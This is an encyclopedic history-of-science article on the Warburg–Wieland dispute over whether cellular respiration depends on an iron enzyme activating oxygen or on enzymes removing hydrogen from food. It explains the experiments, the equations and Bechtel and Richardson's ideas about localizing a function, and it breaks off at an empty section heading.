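# The Warburg–Wieland dispute over cellular respiration and the respiratory chain

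## Respiration, oxidation and the idea of localizing a function

The Warburg–Wieland dispute was a disagreement in biochemistry, from about 1912 to the early 1930s, over how living cells burn their food. Otto Warburg, a cell physiologist in Berlin, credited the process to an iron-containing enzyme that activates oxygen, making it reactive. Heinrich Wieland, a chemist in Munich, credited it to enzymes that remove hydrogen from food molecules, so that oxygen only has to take up the hydrogen. When Warburg won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, *Time* (1931) reported that the two men had been arguing for ten years over whether cellular respiration requires iron. Wieland already had a Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on bile.

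Warburg was right that respiration requires iron, but cells also need Wieland's enzymes. In 1925 David Keilin, a biologist in Cambridge, described the cytochromes, iron-containing proteins that carry electrons. These turned out to connect Wieland's enzymes at one end with Warburg's at the other in a single sequence, the respiratory chain. In his Nobel lecture, *The oxygen-transferring ferment of respiration*, Warburg (1931) already conceded that the food is activated before the iron acts on it, as Wieland's theory required.

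### What happens when a cell burns sugar

Cellular respiration is the use of oxygen by cells to oxidize food molecules, which yields carbon dioxide, water and usable energy. For the sugar glucose the overall equation is

C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂ → 6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O

Fully oxidizing 180 grams of glucose releases about 2,800 kilojoules, whether in a flame or in a cell, but the cell captures part of that energy in a form it can use.

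Oxidation originally meant combining with oxygen. Chemists now define it by electrons: a substance undergoes oxidation when it loses electrons and reduction when it gains them, and since the electrons have to go somewhere, the two always occur together. In the molecules of living things electrons often leave in company with hydrogen nuclei, so the loss of hydrogen counts as an oxidation. The dye indigo makes a good small example, which Olof Hammarsten (1914), in *A text-book of physiological chemistry*, used as well. Indigo has a colourless form, indigo-white, with two extra hydrogen atoms. In air it turns blue:

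indigo-white + O₂ → indigo + H₂O₂

Two hydrogen atoms have moved from the dye to the oxygen, which has become hydrogen peroxide. The dye has been oxidized without gaining any oxygen.

The same bookkeeping works for glucose. One can write its combustion as two half-reactions, with H standing for a hydrogen nucleus plus an electron:

C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 H₂O → 6 CO₂ + 24 H

6 O₂ + 24 H → 12 H₂O

Adding the two equations and cancelling the six surplus waters gives the overall equation again. The equations specify only the starting materials and products, so they do not establish what cells do in between. They do show why there were two places to look, because something has to remove 24 hydrogens from the sugar and water, and something has to transfer them to oxygen.

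Iron comes into the story because its atoms switch easily between two charge states:

Fe²⁺ ⇌ Fe³⁺ + e⁻

Iron with two positive charges is called bivalent (ferrous), and iron with three is called trivalent (ferric). Bivalent iron can give an electron to oxygen and become trivalent, then take an electron from another substance and become bivalent again. A single atom can repeat this cycle indefinitely, so a very small amount of iron can pass on a very large number of electrons. In his lecture, Warburg estimated that the iron in his respiratory enzyme made up about one gram in ten million grams of cell substance, and he inferred that it must switch between the two forms extremely fast.

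An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. The molecule it acts on is its substrate. An inhibitor slows or stops an enzyme, usually by binding to it. The most important inhibitor in this dispute is cyanide, which nearly halts respiration in most cells. Enzymes were earlier called "ferments", and Warburg kept the older word when he named the iron enzyme *Atmungsferment*, or respiratory ferment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cell Biology* (2019), the physiologist Wilhelm Kühne coined "enzyme" in 1877, from the Greek for "in yeast", at a time when Louis Pasteur maintained that only whole living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 Eduard Buchner added sugar to an extract of destroyed yeast cells, expecting it to act as a preservative, and saw bubbles because the sugar was fermenting without any cells. After that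 it made sense to look for the particular substances behind any process of life, including respiration.

### The puzzle of activation

Sugar keeps for years in an open bowl and needs a flame to burn, yet a human body burns a few hundred grams of it a day at 37 °C. In *Award ceremony speech*, presenting Warburg for the Nobel Prize, Einar Hammarsten (1931) concluded, as everyone in the field had to, that the cell must alter the rather inert oxygen of the air, or the foodstuff, or perhaps both.

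Chemists now attribute the sluggishness of oxygen to its electrons. Two of them are unpaired, whereas all the electrons in a sugar molecule are paired, and quantum mechanics makes a direct reaction between oxygen and sugar very slow. This explanation was not available in 1910, but chemists had a good record of which substances ordinary oxygen gas attacks. Engler and Herzog (1909) reviewed that record with the living body in mind in *Zur chemischen Erkenntnis biologischer Oxydationsreaktionen*. Aldehydes react with oxygen directly, and indigo-white reacts by giving up hydrogen. The normal foodstuffs and their first breakdown products do neither, and among these Engler and Herzog listed the fatty acids and glycerol from fat, most of the amino acids from protein, and the carbohydrates.

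One way out was to suppose that cells first smash these products into smaller fragments which oxygen can attack. Engler and Herzog allowed that this might happen now and then, but they thought the idea mostly unproven and preferred a more general explanation, in which an easily oxidized substance A does the reacting on behalf of a resistant substance B:

A + O₂ → AO₂

AO₂ + B → AO + BO

Oxygen adds to A to form a peroxide, which transfers half of its oxygen to B, a substance that oxygen gas alone would not oxidize. If B can also take the remaining oxygen from AO, A returns to its original state and has acted as a catalyst. Their examples of such a catalyst included iron salts oxidizing in the presence of glucose.

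This peroxide theory, which Carl Engler and Alexei Bach had developed independently in the 1890s, was generally accepted when Olof Hammarsten wrote his textbook. It was the latest of several theories that put the change in the oxygen. Christian Schönbein had supposed that the body turns oxygen into ozone, a more reactive form, but ozone is poisonous and nobody could show that it was present in the organism. Felix Hoppe-Seyler had supposed that easily oxidized substances split the oxygen molecule and take one atom, leaving the other free to attack something more resistant. Far fewer theories put the change in the food. The plant physiologist Wilhelm Pfeffer argued in 1890 that a substance becomes oxidizable only once the cell has drawn it into its metabolism, but he didn't identify a chemical step.

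The question was still open when Olof Hammarsten summarized it in his 1914 textbook. No one had used any of the known oxidizing agents to carry out a deep oxidation, one that goes most of the way to carbon dioxide and water, outside the organism. In many cases chemists could not tell whether an enzyme or a plain metal salt was responsible. Even the role of metals was in doubt. Gabriel Bertrand attributed the action of the oxidizing enzymes of plants to their manganese, while Bach had prepared such enzymes free of both manganese and iron. Hammarsten suggested that oxidation in the body might go step by step, with different agents for successive stages. This was close to the eventual answer, but he could not yet say what the steps or the agents were.

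### Measuring respiration

To test these ideas, an experimenter had to measure how fast a living sample used oxygen and how the rate changed when something interfered. The standard method became manometry, which measures a gas by the pressure it exerts in a closed vessel.

The experimenter seals a thin slice of living tissue, or cells suspended in fluid, in a small glass flask connected to a manometer, a narrow tube of liquid that shows the pressure inside. A water bath keeps the temperature constant, and continuous shaking keeps the fluid supplied with oxygen. A little alkali in a separate well of the flask absorbs the carbon dioxide the cells give off, so as they take up oxygen, the pressure drops and the liquid moves. Without the alkali, the pressure would hardly change, because a cell burning glucose gives off a molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of oxygen it takes in.

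The arithmetic is short. If the liquid falls by *h* millimetres while the gas volume stays fixed, the oxygen consumed is *x* = *h* · *k*, where *k* is a constant of the flask:

*k* = (V_G · 273/T + V_F · α) / P₀

V_G is the volume of gas in the flask and V_F the volume of fluid, T is the absolute temperature, α is the solubility of oxygen in the fluid, and P₀ is normal atmospheric pressure in millimetres of the manometer liquid, about 10,000 for the usual salt solution. With 15 millilitres of gas above 3 millilitres of fluid at 37 °C, *k* is about 1.3, so a fall of one millimetre means the cells have used about 1.3 microlitres of oxygen.

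Warburg achieved that sensitivity, as Nickelsen explains in *Otto Warburg and the Turn to Manometry (1912–1925)*, a history mostly of his work on photosynthesis. Earlier techniques in photosynthesis research had measured gas in millilitres, which required large samples and long experiments. Warburg began with a simple manometer that his father, the physicist Emil Warburg, had built in 1900 to track the formation of ozone. In March 1912 he saw a much better version at Joseph Barcroft's laboratory in Cambridge and modified it for cells and tissue slices.

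The Swedish physiologist Torsten Thunberg also took such measurements, using a small respirometer he had built for single organs. According to Olof Hammarsten, Thunberg found that salts of succinic, citric, malic and fumaric acid sped up the gas exchange of surviving frog muscle. Gas measurements could therefore show both an increase in gas exchange from an added substrate and a decrease from a poison, so both camps could use them.

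The method yields one number for the whole sample, with no information about which part of the cell is responsible. Warburg thought the right choice of chemical reaction could make up for that. Nickelsen quotes his 1928 reply to a critic: if one finds a reaction specific to the component of interest, "the rest of the cell is part of the test tube".

### Decomposition and localization

In his reply, Warburg assumes that there is a component to find. The philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson (1993) examine this assumption and name its parts in *Discovering Complexity*, a book about how scientists explain complex systems. Decomposition is the assumption that an activity of a whole system results from a few subordinate functions that interact little with one another. Localization is the further step of assigning those functions to specific components.

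Localizing a function commits an investigator to the claim that something real performs it. Bechtel and Richardson say that this component need not be one continuous piece of the system. Nor does the investigator have to know where it is, since it can be enough to interfere with it selectively and observe what happens. In this sense Warburg localized the activation of oxygen in an iron enzyme that he had never isolated and could not have pointed to under a microscope.

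A direct localization attributes a whole activity to a single component. Bechtel and Richardson's examples include attributing vision to the rear lobes of the brain and a given reaction in the cell to a specialized enzyme. A complex localization divides the activity into several functions, assigns them to different components, and explains the activity by how those components interact. In the simplest case, each component passes its product to the next. For respiration, a direct localization would attribute the oxidation of food in cells to one kind of enzyme. A complex one would have one component take hydrogen from the food and another deliver it, or its electrons, to oxygen.

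According to Bechtel and Richardson, researchers usually try direct localization early, and it seldom survives. They do not consider the attempt a mistake. People have trouble with more than a few interacting variables, so an investigator facing an unfamiliar system has to simplify, and the simplest assumption is that a single part is responsible. The failure of that assumption often reveals an influence that nobody had considered.

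The approach as a whole can still fail, because not every system can be divided neatly into separate parts. It works best where each component runs mostly on its own internal principles and affects the others only through its output. In what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system, the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does, for instance through feedback. Cell metabolism is one of their cautionary cases. Early in the twentieth century, biochemists, Thunberg among them, treated it as a linear series of reactions. The discovery of coenzymes, small molecules that work together with enzymes, showed that this picture was badly oversimplified.

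Investigators can look for a system's components in two ways. They can work from the top down, guessing a set of steps that would produce the activity and then looking for whatever carries them out. Justus Liebig did this in 1842, when he worked out a complete scheme of animal nutrition from the chemical composition of food and waste products alone. The scheme fitted his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that it was wrong, because animals build complex substances as well as breaking them down. Investigators can also start from the parts, damaging, removing or poisoning one of them to see what the system can no longer do. Bechtel and Richardson place the chemical poisoning studies of biochemistry in this second group, alongside the brain-lesion experiments of nineteenth-century physiologists.

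They pass on a warning about experiments of that second sort from the psychologist R. L. Gregory. Removing a resistor from a radio may make it hum, and someone who knew nothing about radios might conclude that the resistor was a hum-suppressor. But no part of the circuit has the function of suppressing hums. The resistor does something else, and the rest of the circuit hums without it. Gregory's point, which he made in 1961 about brain lesions, was that damage to a part can have a specific and repeatable effect even if that part has at most an indirect connection with the behaviour that suffers.

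The warning applies to cyanide as well as to resistors. If a poison stops cells from taking up oxygen, oxygen uptake depends on whatever the poison has bound. The result does not show that the poisoned part carries out respiration by itself, or what the part contributes when it is working. Bechtel and Richardson advise using several kinds of interference on the same system, because one alone is easy to misread, and accepting an assignment of functions only when it also explains how the components together produce the normal result.

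## Warburg's theory: an iron enzyme that activates oxygen

### Sea-urchin eggs

Warburg came to iron through his work on sea-urchin eggs. According to Otto (2016), in *Warburg effect(s)*, he spent the summers of 1908 to 1911 at the zoological station in Naples, where he found that an egg takes up six to seven times as much oxygen after fertilization as before. The eggs suited his experiments because he could divide one batch into equal portions, treat each differently and compare them. He could also check under the microscope whether a treatment had interfered with development. This mattered because a change in respiration can be a side effect of something else. For example, yeast that uses more oxygen when fed may only be growing faster.

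Warburg (1910) showed in *Über die Oxydationen in lebenden Zellen nach Versuchen am Seeigelei* that the sixfold rise in a sea urchin egg's respiration at fertilization does not depend on cell division. A trace of the anaesthetic phenylurethane stopped division completely but reduced oxygen uptake by at most 20 per cent. Jacques Loeb had already shown that eggs deprived of oxygen stop dividing, so division depended on respiration.

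In Warburg's experiments, a portion of fertilized eggs that took up about 0.37 millilitres of oxygen in plain sea water took up only 0.12 when the water contained 0.25 milligrams of cyanide per litre, and 0.07 at ten times that concentration. At the lower dose the eggs kept dividing, very slowly but otherwise normally, much as if they had been cooled. When acid reduced respiration by the same amount, development stopped altogether. Warburg had evidence that acid acts only at the surface of the egg, whereas cyanide gets inside.

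He didn't yet connect any of this with iron. The paper's main conclusion concerned the membrane around the egg, which he thought somehow took part in oxidation, perhaps electrically. Iron salts appear in the paper only in a list of metals that had no effect on cell division when he added them to the sea water.

### Two kinds of poison

Warburg found his next clue by combining poisons. In *Über Hemmung der Blausäurewirkung in lebenden Zellen*, submitted in November 1911, he used the red blood cells of geese, which have nuclei and respire well when young. Urethanes, a family of anaesthetics, slowed the cells' respiration. Larger urethane molecules, which collect more readily on surfaces, worked at lower concentrations. Ethylurethane cut respiration by roughly a third at 340 millimoles per litre, propylurethane at 97 and butylurethane at 30. Potassium cyanide had the same effect at 0.05, one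 six-hundredth of the butylurethane concentration.

Most pairs of inhibitors had additive effects. Formaldehyde alone reduced respiration by 36 per cent, butylurethane alone by 33, and the two together by 64. Cyanide was an exception. In one trial, cyanide alone reduced respiration by 43 per cent and a weak dose of butylurethane alone reduced it by 8 per cent, but the two together reduced it by only 17 per cent. Cells heavily poisoned with cyanide respired up to about 50 per cent faster when Warburg added a urethane or an alcohol, although these substances are themselves inhibitors.

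He suggested that the anaesthetic pushed some of the cyanide off a surface inside the cell. Other chemists had seen this happen on animal charcoal, where a substance that clings strongly drives off one that clings less strongly. He admitted that he could not support the idea well enough to give it much weight. He still had two modes of poisoning to explain. Anaesthetics seemed to act physically by crowding a surface, which took large amounts and depended on how well they stuck to it. Cyanide worked in amounts far too small for crowding, so it probably reacted chemically with something scarce.

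In 1913 he also found that respiration could continue outside the cell. Extracts of guinea-pig liver kept taking up oxygen, and most of the uptake was by small suspended granules, which he called *grana*. Biologists later identified the granules as mitochondria, where most of the cell's respiration takes place. At the time, the result fit his interest in surfaces, since a suspension of fine particles has a large surface area.

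### Adding iron to broken eggs

Warburg found unfertilized sea-urchin eggs even more convenient than liver, because he could largely destroy their structure without slowing their oxygen uptake, and so treat respiration as a reaction in a test tube. In *Über die Rolle des Eisens in der Atmung des Seeigeleis*, Warburg (1914) first measured how much iron the eggs contain. He burned them to ash, dissolved the iron in acid and compared the red colour it gave with thiocyanate against a series of known solutions. He found a few hundredths of a milligram of iron per gram of dry matter.

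Warburg then added iron salt to the fluid from broken eggs. In a typical run, 1.5 millilitres of fluid with 0.008 milligrams of added iron took up 72 per cent more oxygen in an hour than the same volume without it, and 0.017 milligrams gave a rise of 109 per cent. Much larger doses did little more. No other metal salt he tried sped up the uptake. He stressed that the effective amounts were of the same order as the iron already in the egg. By his own figures, the sample already contained about 0.005 milligrams, so he had to add roughly three times that amount to double the rate.

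Warburg had two pieces of evidence that the added iron was promoting respiration rather than oxidizing something unrelated to it. First, iron added after four or five hours, when the fluid had almost stopped respiring, raised oxygen uptake by about 16 cubic millimetres, compared with 60 when the same dose was added to fresh fluid. The iron was evidently passing oxygen to a substance that respiration uses up. Second, ethylurethane inhibited the normal uptake and the iron-boosted uptake almost equally, by 36 and 32 per cent at one dose and by 78 per cent each at a higher one.

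He still had to show that the egg's own iron could do what his iron salt did. Linolenic acid, a fatty acid, oxidizes much faster in the presence of iron, so he used it to test this. It made almost no difference in fresh fluid, and he supposed this was because the egg's own substances were already competing for the iron. But in fluid that had run down for three hours, the sample with linolenic acid took up 88 cubic millimetres of oxygen in 100 minutes, while the sample without it took up 11. Linolenic acid by itself accounted for only 14.

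From these results Warburg proposed that iron catalyzes respiration in the egg, with bivalent iron taking up the oxygen first. The idea fits the peroxide scheme of Engler and Bach, with iron as the catalyst. It also explained why so little cyanide is needed to inhibit respiration. Cyanide forms a stable complex with iron, and the egg contains very little iron.

Warburg acknowledged that he had not proved normal respiration uses iron. He wrote that one could still maintain that added iron speeds up respiration while normal respiration does not use it, but only by a strained argument and by assuming coincidences. His carbon dioxide measurements gave this objection some support. If iron sped up the whole process, the extra oxygen consumed should have been matched by extra carbon dioxide. Twice he found nearly one extra molecule of carbon dioxide for each extra molecule of oxygen, more often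 about half that, and in two experiments none.

In the test tube, iron salt sped up the oxidation of tartaric acid, linolenic acid and some sulphur compounds, but Warburg also listed many substances that it left practically untouched, among them fumaric acid and protein. Warburg and Meyerhof had found, in *Oxydation von Lecithin usw*, that when they added iron salt to an alcohol-ether extract of sea-urchin sperm, it consumed oxygen as fast as the living sperm. They had to use more iron than the cells contain on average, though they pointed out that nobody knew how concentrated the iron was at the places in the cell where it worked.

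### The charcoal model

After the First World War, Warburg built a cell-free model of respiration using blood charcoal, which is made by charring blood. The charcoal adsorbs many dissolved substances, holding them on its surface. In 1921 he and his assistant Erwin Negelein shook amino acids, including cystine, with blood charcoal in air at about body temperature. The amino acids took up oxygen and broke down to carbon dioxide and ammonia, as they do in the body. In plain water they would have lasted indefinitely.

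The charcoal also responded to poisons as cells do. Urethanes slowed the oxidation, and the better a urethane stuck to charcoal, the less of it Warburg needed. This fitted his idea that urethanes displace the amino acid from the surface. Cyanide stopped the oxidation at concentrations too low to displace any noticeable amount of amino acid, so it must have attacked a small part of the surface where the reaction took place.

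Warburg concluded that this part contained iron. Blood charcoal contains iron from the red pigment of the blood, and charring pure haemin, the iron compound in that pigment, gave a very active catalyst. Charcoal from pure sugar, which has no iron, was a poor catalyst, and heating it with iron salt did not help much. Heating iron salt with charcoal that contained nitrogen, however, produced an active catalyst. Warburg inferred that the iron had to be bound to nitrogen, as it is in haem.

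The charcoal model made it plausible that a surface containing iron could burn a foodstuff at body temperature without an enzyme. But charcoal is not an enzyme, and the fact that cyanide inhibits both charcoal and the cell's own catalyst shows at most that both depend on a metal that cyanide binds. The model also oxidized amino acids, whereas most cells mainly burn sugars and fats.

In 1924 Warburg gave the theory its lasting form by declaring iron the oxygen-transferring part of the *Atmungsferment*. According to Dean Burk's biography *Warburg, Otto Heinrich*, Warburg considered this his most original discovery. In his theory, oxygen gas reacts only with bivalent iron, and food reacts only with the oxidized iron that results. This is a direct localization in Bechtel and Richardson's sense. Warburg still knew nothing about the enzyme itself except that it contained iron.

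### Studying an enzyme through its inhibitors

Warburg thought it hopeless to isolate the enzyme. In *The chemical constitution of respiration ferment* (1928), he explained that enzymes are unstable and present in extremely small amounts, and that chemists usually destroyed them in trying to separate them from everything else. The respiratory enzyme was also far too dilute to identify by the ordinary method of adding reagents and watching for a colour or a precipitate.

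Warburg looked for substances that reversibly stop respiration and measured the change in oxygen uptake. Any substance that halts the enzyme must have reacted with it, so knowing which substances work, and under what conditions, reveals something about the enzyme's chemistry. The method works even with little enzyme, because the manometer measures oxygen consumption rather than the enzyme itself, and the enzyme stays in a living, breathing cell throughout. The inhibitor must be specific, however, because a poison that attacked several components at once would give results that are hard to interpret.

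Cyanide and carbon monoxide were his main tools, and they catch the iron at opposite points in its cycle. Cyanide binds trivalent iron. In the simplified notation of Warburg's time, it takes the place of an OH group on the iron:

Fe³⁺–OH + HCN → Fe³⁺–CN + H₂O

With cyanide attached, the iron cannot accept an electron from the food side, and it stays in the oxidized form. (In 1914 Warburg had supposed that cyanide captured bivalent iron.) Carbon monoxide binds bivalent iron, the form that is waiting for oxygen:

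Fe²⁺ + O₂ → Fe²⁺O₂

Fe²⁺ + CO → Fe²⁺CO

Chemists now explain the difference by charge. The cyanide ion is negative and binds well to the more positive trivalent iron. Carbon monoxide is neutral and binds strongly only if the metal can donate some electron density to it, which bivalent iron does more easily.

Warburg could distinguish inhibition by carbon monoxide from inhibition by cyanide by changing the oxygen supply. Extra oxygen relieves carbon monoxide inhibition because the two gases compete for the same bivalent iron. It does not relieve inhibition by cyanide, which binds to iron that has already reacted with oxygen.

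### Carbon monoxide against oxygen

He discovered the carbon monoxide effect in yeast by going to extremes. Burk reports that he raised the carbon monoxide from 5 per cent of the gas to 95 per cent or more. The inhibition depended on the ratio of carbon monoxide to oxygen, and Warburg expressed it in a formula:

*n* / (1 − *n*) · CO / O₂ = *K*

Here *n* is the fraction of normal respiration that remains, CO and O₂ are the pressures of the two gases, and *K* is a constant that depends on the type of cell.

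The formula follows from the competition. Suppose that carbon monoxide blocks a fraction 1 − *n* of the enzyme's iron, leaving a fraction *n* free to react with oxygen. If the two gases compete for the same sites, the ratio of free to blocked iron, *n* / (1 − *n*), is proportional to the ratio of oxygen to carbon monoxide. When the ratio of carbon monoxide to oxygen equals *K*, half of the iron is blocked and respiration runs at half speed. This assumes that respiration slows in proportion to the iron blocked, which would not hold if the cell had more of this iron than it needed.

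For yeast in the dark Warburg found a *K* of about 9. In a mixture of 95 per cent carbon monoxide and 5 per cent oxygen, the ratio of the gases is 19, so

*n* / (1 − *n*) = 9 / 19, and *n* = 9 / 28 ≈ 0.32

The yeast respires at about a third of its normal rate. With 5 per cent carbon monoxide and 20 per cent oxygen, the ratio is only 0.25 and *n* is 0.97, a loss small enough to overlook. This is why the effect appeared only at such high pressures.

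The same constant distinguishes the enzyme from haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier. Haemoglobin binds carbon monoxide over two hundred times more strongly than oxygen, whereas the enzyme in yeast prefers oxygen about ninefold. Carbon monoxide therefore poisons people by binding to their haemoglobin, at pressures much too low to affect the respiration of their cells. Cyanide kills by stopping cellular respiration.

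### Respiration under light

Carbon monoxide's competition with oxygen pointed to bivalent iron, but many iron compounds bind carbon monoxide. The effect of light narrowed the possibilities. In 1891 Ludwig Mond and Carl Langer had found that iron pentacarbonyl, a compound of iron and carbon monoxide, gives off carbon monoxide in light. John Haldane had found the same for carbon monoxide haemoglobin a few years later. Otto credits the physiologist A. V. Hill with drawing Warburg's attention to the effect of light during a visit to the laboratory.

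In 1926 Warburg and Fritz Kubowitz put living cells in a mixture of carbon monoxide and oxygen. Respiration failed in the dark and returned when they switched on a lamp, and they could repeat this with the same cells as often as they liked. Light broke the bond between iron and carbon monoxide, freeing the iron to react with oxygen, and in the dark the carbon monoxide bound to it again. In his Nobel lecture Warburg called the reaction specific for carbonyl compounds of iron, in which carbon monoxide is attached to the metal. The experiment thus showed in living cells that the catalyst that reacts with oxygen contains iron, which the charcoal experiments had only suggested by analogy.

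The light effect did not show which kind of iron compound was involved. Cysteine, a sulphur-containing amino acid, forms an iron compound that contains no haem but also binds carbon monoxide and releases it under light. To decide the matter, Warburg and Negelein used the light effect to measure the enzyme's colour.

A pigment's absorption spectrum records how strongly it absorbs each wavelength of light. Normally one shines light through a solution and measures how much comes out, but the respiratory enzyme was too dilute for that, and other pigments in the cell also absorb light. However, only light absorbed by the enzyme's carbon monoxide compound can split that compound and restore respiration. The increase in respiration at each wavelength therefore shows how much light the compound absorbed, even with other pigments present.

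The measurement had four steps. First they kept colourless cells in the dark in carbon monoxide and oxygen and recorded the low rate of respiration. They then shone light of a single wavelength on the cells, having measured its intensity *i* in quanta, the smallest units of light. Next they measured the increase in respiration, *W*. Finally they repeated this at another wavelength and compared the two:

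β₁ / β₂ = (W₁ / W₂) · (i₂ / i₁)

β is the absorption coefficient, the measure of how strongly the enzyme's carbon monoxide compound absorbs that wavelength. If blue and yellow light of equal quantum intensity raised the respiration by 10 units and 1 unit, the compound would absorb blue ten times as strongly as yellow.

The formula assumes that each absorbed quantum releases one molecule of carbon monoxide, whatever its wavelength. Warburg's laboratory confirmed this for pure iron compounds such as carbon monoxide pyridine haemochromogen, whose colour and light reaction could be measured directly. The method also required a layer of cells thin enough to let almost all the light through. Red blood cells and green plant cells were unsuitable because of their strong pigments.

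These ratios give the shape of the spectrum but not its height. For that Warburg used time. When the light comes on, respiration doesn't jump to its new level at once, because splitting the carbon monoxide compound takes a short while. A strongly coloured enzyme catches more quanta per second and loses its carbon monoxide sooner. If one neglects the carbon monoxide that rebinds in the meantime, half of the compound has split after a time

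t ≈ 0.69 / (i · β)

so the half-time and the intensity together give β itself. The enzyme proved to absorb as strongly as the strongest pigments then known. At a concentration of one mole per litre, a layer only 20 nanometres thick would halve the intensity of blue light at 436 nanometres. Cells look colourless only because they hold so little of it.

### The spectrum of a haem compound

Warburg and Negelein began with 16 wavelengths, which they isolated from powerful lamps with filters and monochromators, instruments that pass a narrow range of wavelengths. By 1931 Kubowitz and Erwin Haas had added another 15, giving the curve 31 points from 254 nanometres in the ultraviolet to 660 in the red. The curve had a very high band in the blue, near 430 nanometres, and much lower bands in the green and yellow, the last near 590. It also had bands in the ultraviolet.

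Warburg recognized this as the pattern of a haem compound. The carbon monoxide compounds of haemoglobin and other haem proteins have the same tall blue band and smaller bands at longer wavelengths, and they absorb about as strongly. He based the identification on the positions, relative heights and absolute height of the bands together. He attributed the ultraviolet bands to the protein that carries the haem.

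The enzyme's absorption bands were close to those of blood pigment but lay 13 to 20 nanometres nearer the red, so Warburg concluded that its haem was not the ordinary red one. He also ruled out the green haems, made by replacing the magnesium in chlorophyll with iron, because they absorb strongly in the red and the enzyme does not. That left an intermediate group, whose solutions look red or green depending on the thickness of the layer. The most similar natural haem he found came from the blood pigment of *Spirographis*, a marine bristle-worm. He compared the procedure to the way astronomers analyse starlight to identify substances they cannot collect.

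An indirect method like this needs to be tested on a case where the answer is known. Hans Krebs, then working in Warburg's laboratory, provided the starting point for such a test. He dissolved cysteine in water and pyridine, a nitrogen-containing solvent, added a trace of haemin and shook the mixture with air. The haemin transferred oxygen to the cysteine. Carbon monoxide stopped the reaction in the dark, and light restored it. Cyanide also stopped the reaction. Raising the oxygen pressure weakened the inhibition by carbon monoxide but not by cyanide, just as in cells.

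Warburg and Negelein then applied the whole light procedure to this mixture as if the catalyst were unknown. They calculated the catalyst's absorption spectrum from the increase in reaction rate at each wavelength, and the result agreed with the spectrum of the same haemin measured directly. This strongly supports the calculation, because an error in the quantum rule or in the treatment of intensities would have distorted the calculated curve.

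### The food's side of the reaction

The light experiments partly answer Gregory's warning about damaged parts. They showed that the poisoned component contains haem iron, that it binds carbon monoxide in place of oxygen, and that respiration recovers as light frees the iron from carbon monoxide. This is good evidence that the enzyme's own function is to react with oxygen, and no later work overturned it.

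The spectrum doesn't show how the food gives up its electrons to the iron. The method can't detect a catalyst that doesn't bind carbon monoxide, however necessary that catalyst may be, because its absorption adds nothing to the light effect. A chain of several enzymes ending in a haem protein would give the same spectrum as a single haem protein that attacked sugar directly. Haemin could oxidize cysteine in a test tube, but oxygen attacks cysteine fairly easily anyway. Warburg conceded in 1931 that the cell's ordinary fuel, by contrast, has to be activated first.

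Warburg's early work had hinted at this. In 1910 he noted that the respiration rate of sea-urchin eggs did not depend on the oxygen pressure. He reasoned that the transfer of oxygen must be much faster than the formation of the substances that take it up. If so, the preparation of the food usually limits respiration, and an enzyme that handles oxygen would not normally set the rate, even if it were indispensable.

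The theory also extended to more types of cells than the evidence covered. In several algae, neither cyanide nor carbon monoxide inhibited respiration, and both could even speed it up, which puzzled Warburg. In animal tissue, even after cyanide had stopped oxygen uptake, something could still transfer hydrogen from food molecules to the dye methylene blue.

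## Wieland's theory: enzymes that remove hydrogen from food molecules

Heinrich Wieland was an organic chemist whose work on respiration grew out of experiments with palladium. In 1912 he was using palladium black, a very fine palladium powder, to add hydrogen to organic molecules. Palladium makes hydrogen gas reactive at room temperature. By comparison, nickel has to be at about 150 °C to hydrogenate a fat, according to Maxted's textbook *Catalytic Hydrogenation and Reduction* (1919).

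A catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions, so a metal that adds hydrogen to molecules should also be able to remove it. Wieland confirmed this with palladium black, which turned hydroquinone into quinone and dihydronaphthalene into naphthalene, and absorbed the hydrogen. He concluded that the enzymes of respiration remove hydrogen from food molecules in the same way.

### Oxidation without oxygen

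With alcohol, the palladium reaction is

CH₃CH₂OH → CH₃CHO + 2 H

The product is acetaldehyde, and the two hydrogens stay on the metal. The reaction soon stops because the palladium fills up with hydrogen, but it continues if the vessel also contains quinone or the dye methylene blue, which take the hydrogen off the metal. Wieland could do all this with air excluded, so the alcohol was oxidized without oxygen gas.

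Aldehydes were a harder case, because their oxidation looks like a plain addition of oxygen. Acetaldehyde, C₂H₄O, becomes acetic acid, C₂H₄O₂, and no hydrogen has gone missing. Wieland proposed that the aldehyde first takes up a molecule of water, and that the resulting hydrate then loses hydrogen:

CH₃CHO + H₂O → CH₃CH(OH)₂

CH₃CH(OH)₂ → CH₃COOH + 2 H

2 H + quinone → hydroquinone

The acid's extra oxygen atom therefore comes from water. In support of this, Wieland found that palladium converted moist aldehydes into acids without air but had almost no effect on dry ones.

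The same device works for a whole food molecule such as glucose. Its half-reaction needs six molecules of water, which in Wieland's scheme supply the oxygen that the sugar lacks for making six molecules of carbon dioxide. The oxygen a person breathes in ends up only in water. This is correct for the main route by which cells burn food, but Wieland thought it was true of every biological oxidation. *The Isoenzymic Diketocamphane Monooxygenases of Pseudomonas putida ATCC 17453*, a history of one group of bacterial enzymes, describes that view as dominant until the mid-1950s, when laboratories in the United States and Japan began to challenge it. Biochemists now know many enzymes that insert an atom from oxygen gas directly into a molecule.

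Carbon monoxide tested the scheme harder still, since it has no hydrogen to lose. It burns over moist palladium, and chemists had supposed that the gas, water and oxygen all react together, giving carbon dioxide and hydrogen peroxide. Wieland (1912), in *Combustion of Carbon Monoxide*, reported that the reaction does not depend on the oxygen of the air, and gave it a route through formic acid:

CO + H₂O → HCOOH → CO₂ + 2 H

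To collect the formic acid, Wieland directed a carbon monoxide flame onto ice. He neutralized the meltwater with barium hydroxide, filtered it and detected the acid with silver nitrate. In another paper of the same year, *Mechanism of Oxidation Process* (1912), he found it in distilled water under an ordinary Bunsen flame and in a methane flame.

The flame experiments are weaker evidence than the palladium experiments. Finding formic acid in the water shows that some of it forms in the flame or as the gases cool, but not that most of the carbon monoxide becomes formic acid before it becomes carbon dioxide. Chemists now attribute water's role in such flames to OH radicals, which are very reactive fragments of water molecules. The palladium reactions were slower and cleaner, and Wieland could run them without any air.

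Even there, nobody knew how the metal worked, and Maxted wrote that there was very little experimental evidence. Paul Sabatier, who had discovered the catalytic power of nickel, thought that the metal and hydrogen formed an unstable compound, but Maxted considered a more physical explanation just as defensible. When Wieland spoke of activated hydrogen, he was therefore describing only the result, that the metal loosened hydrogen in the substrate enough for something else to take it.

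### Oxygen as one acceptor among several

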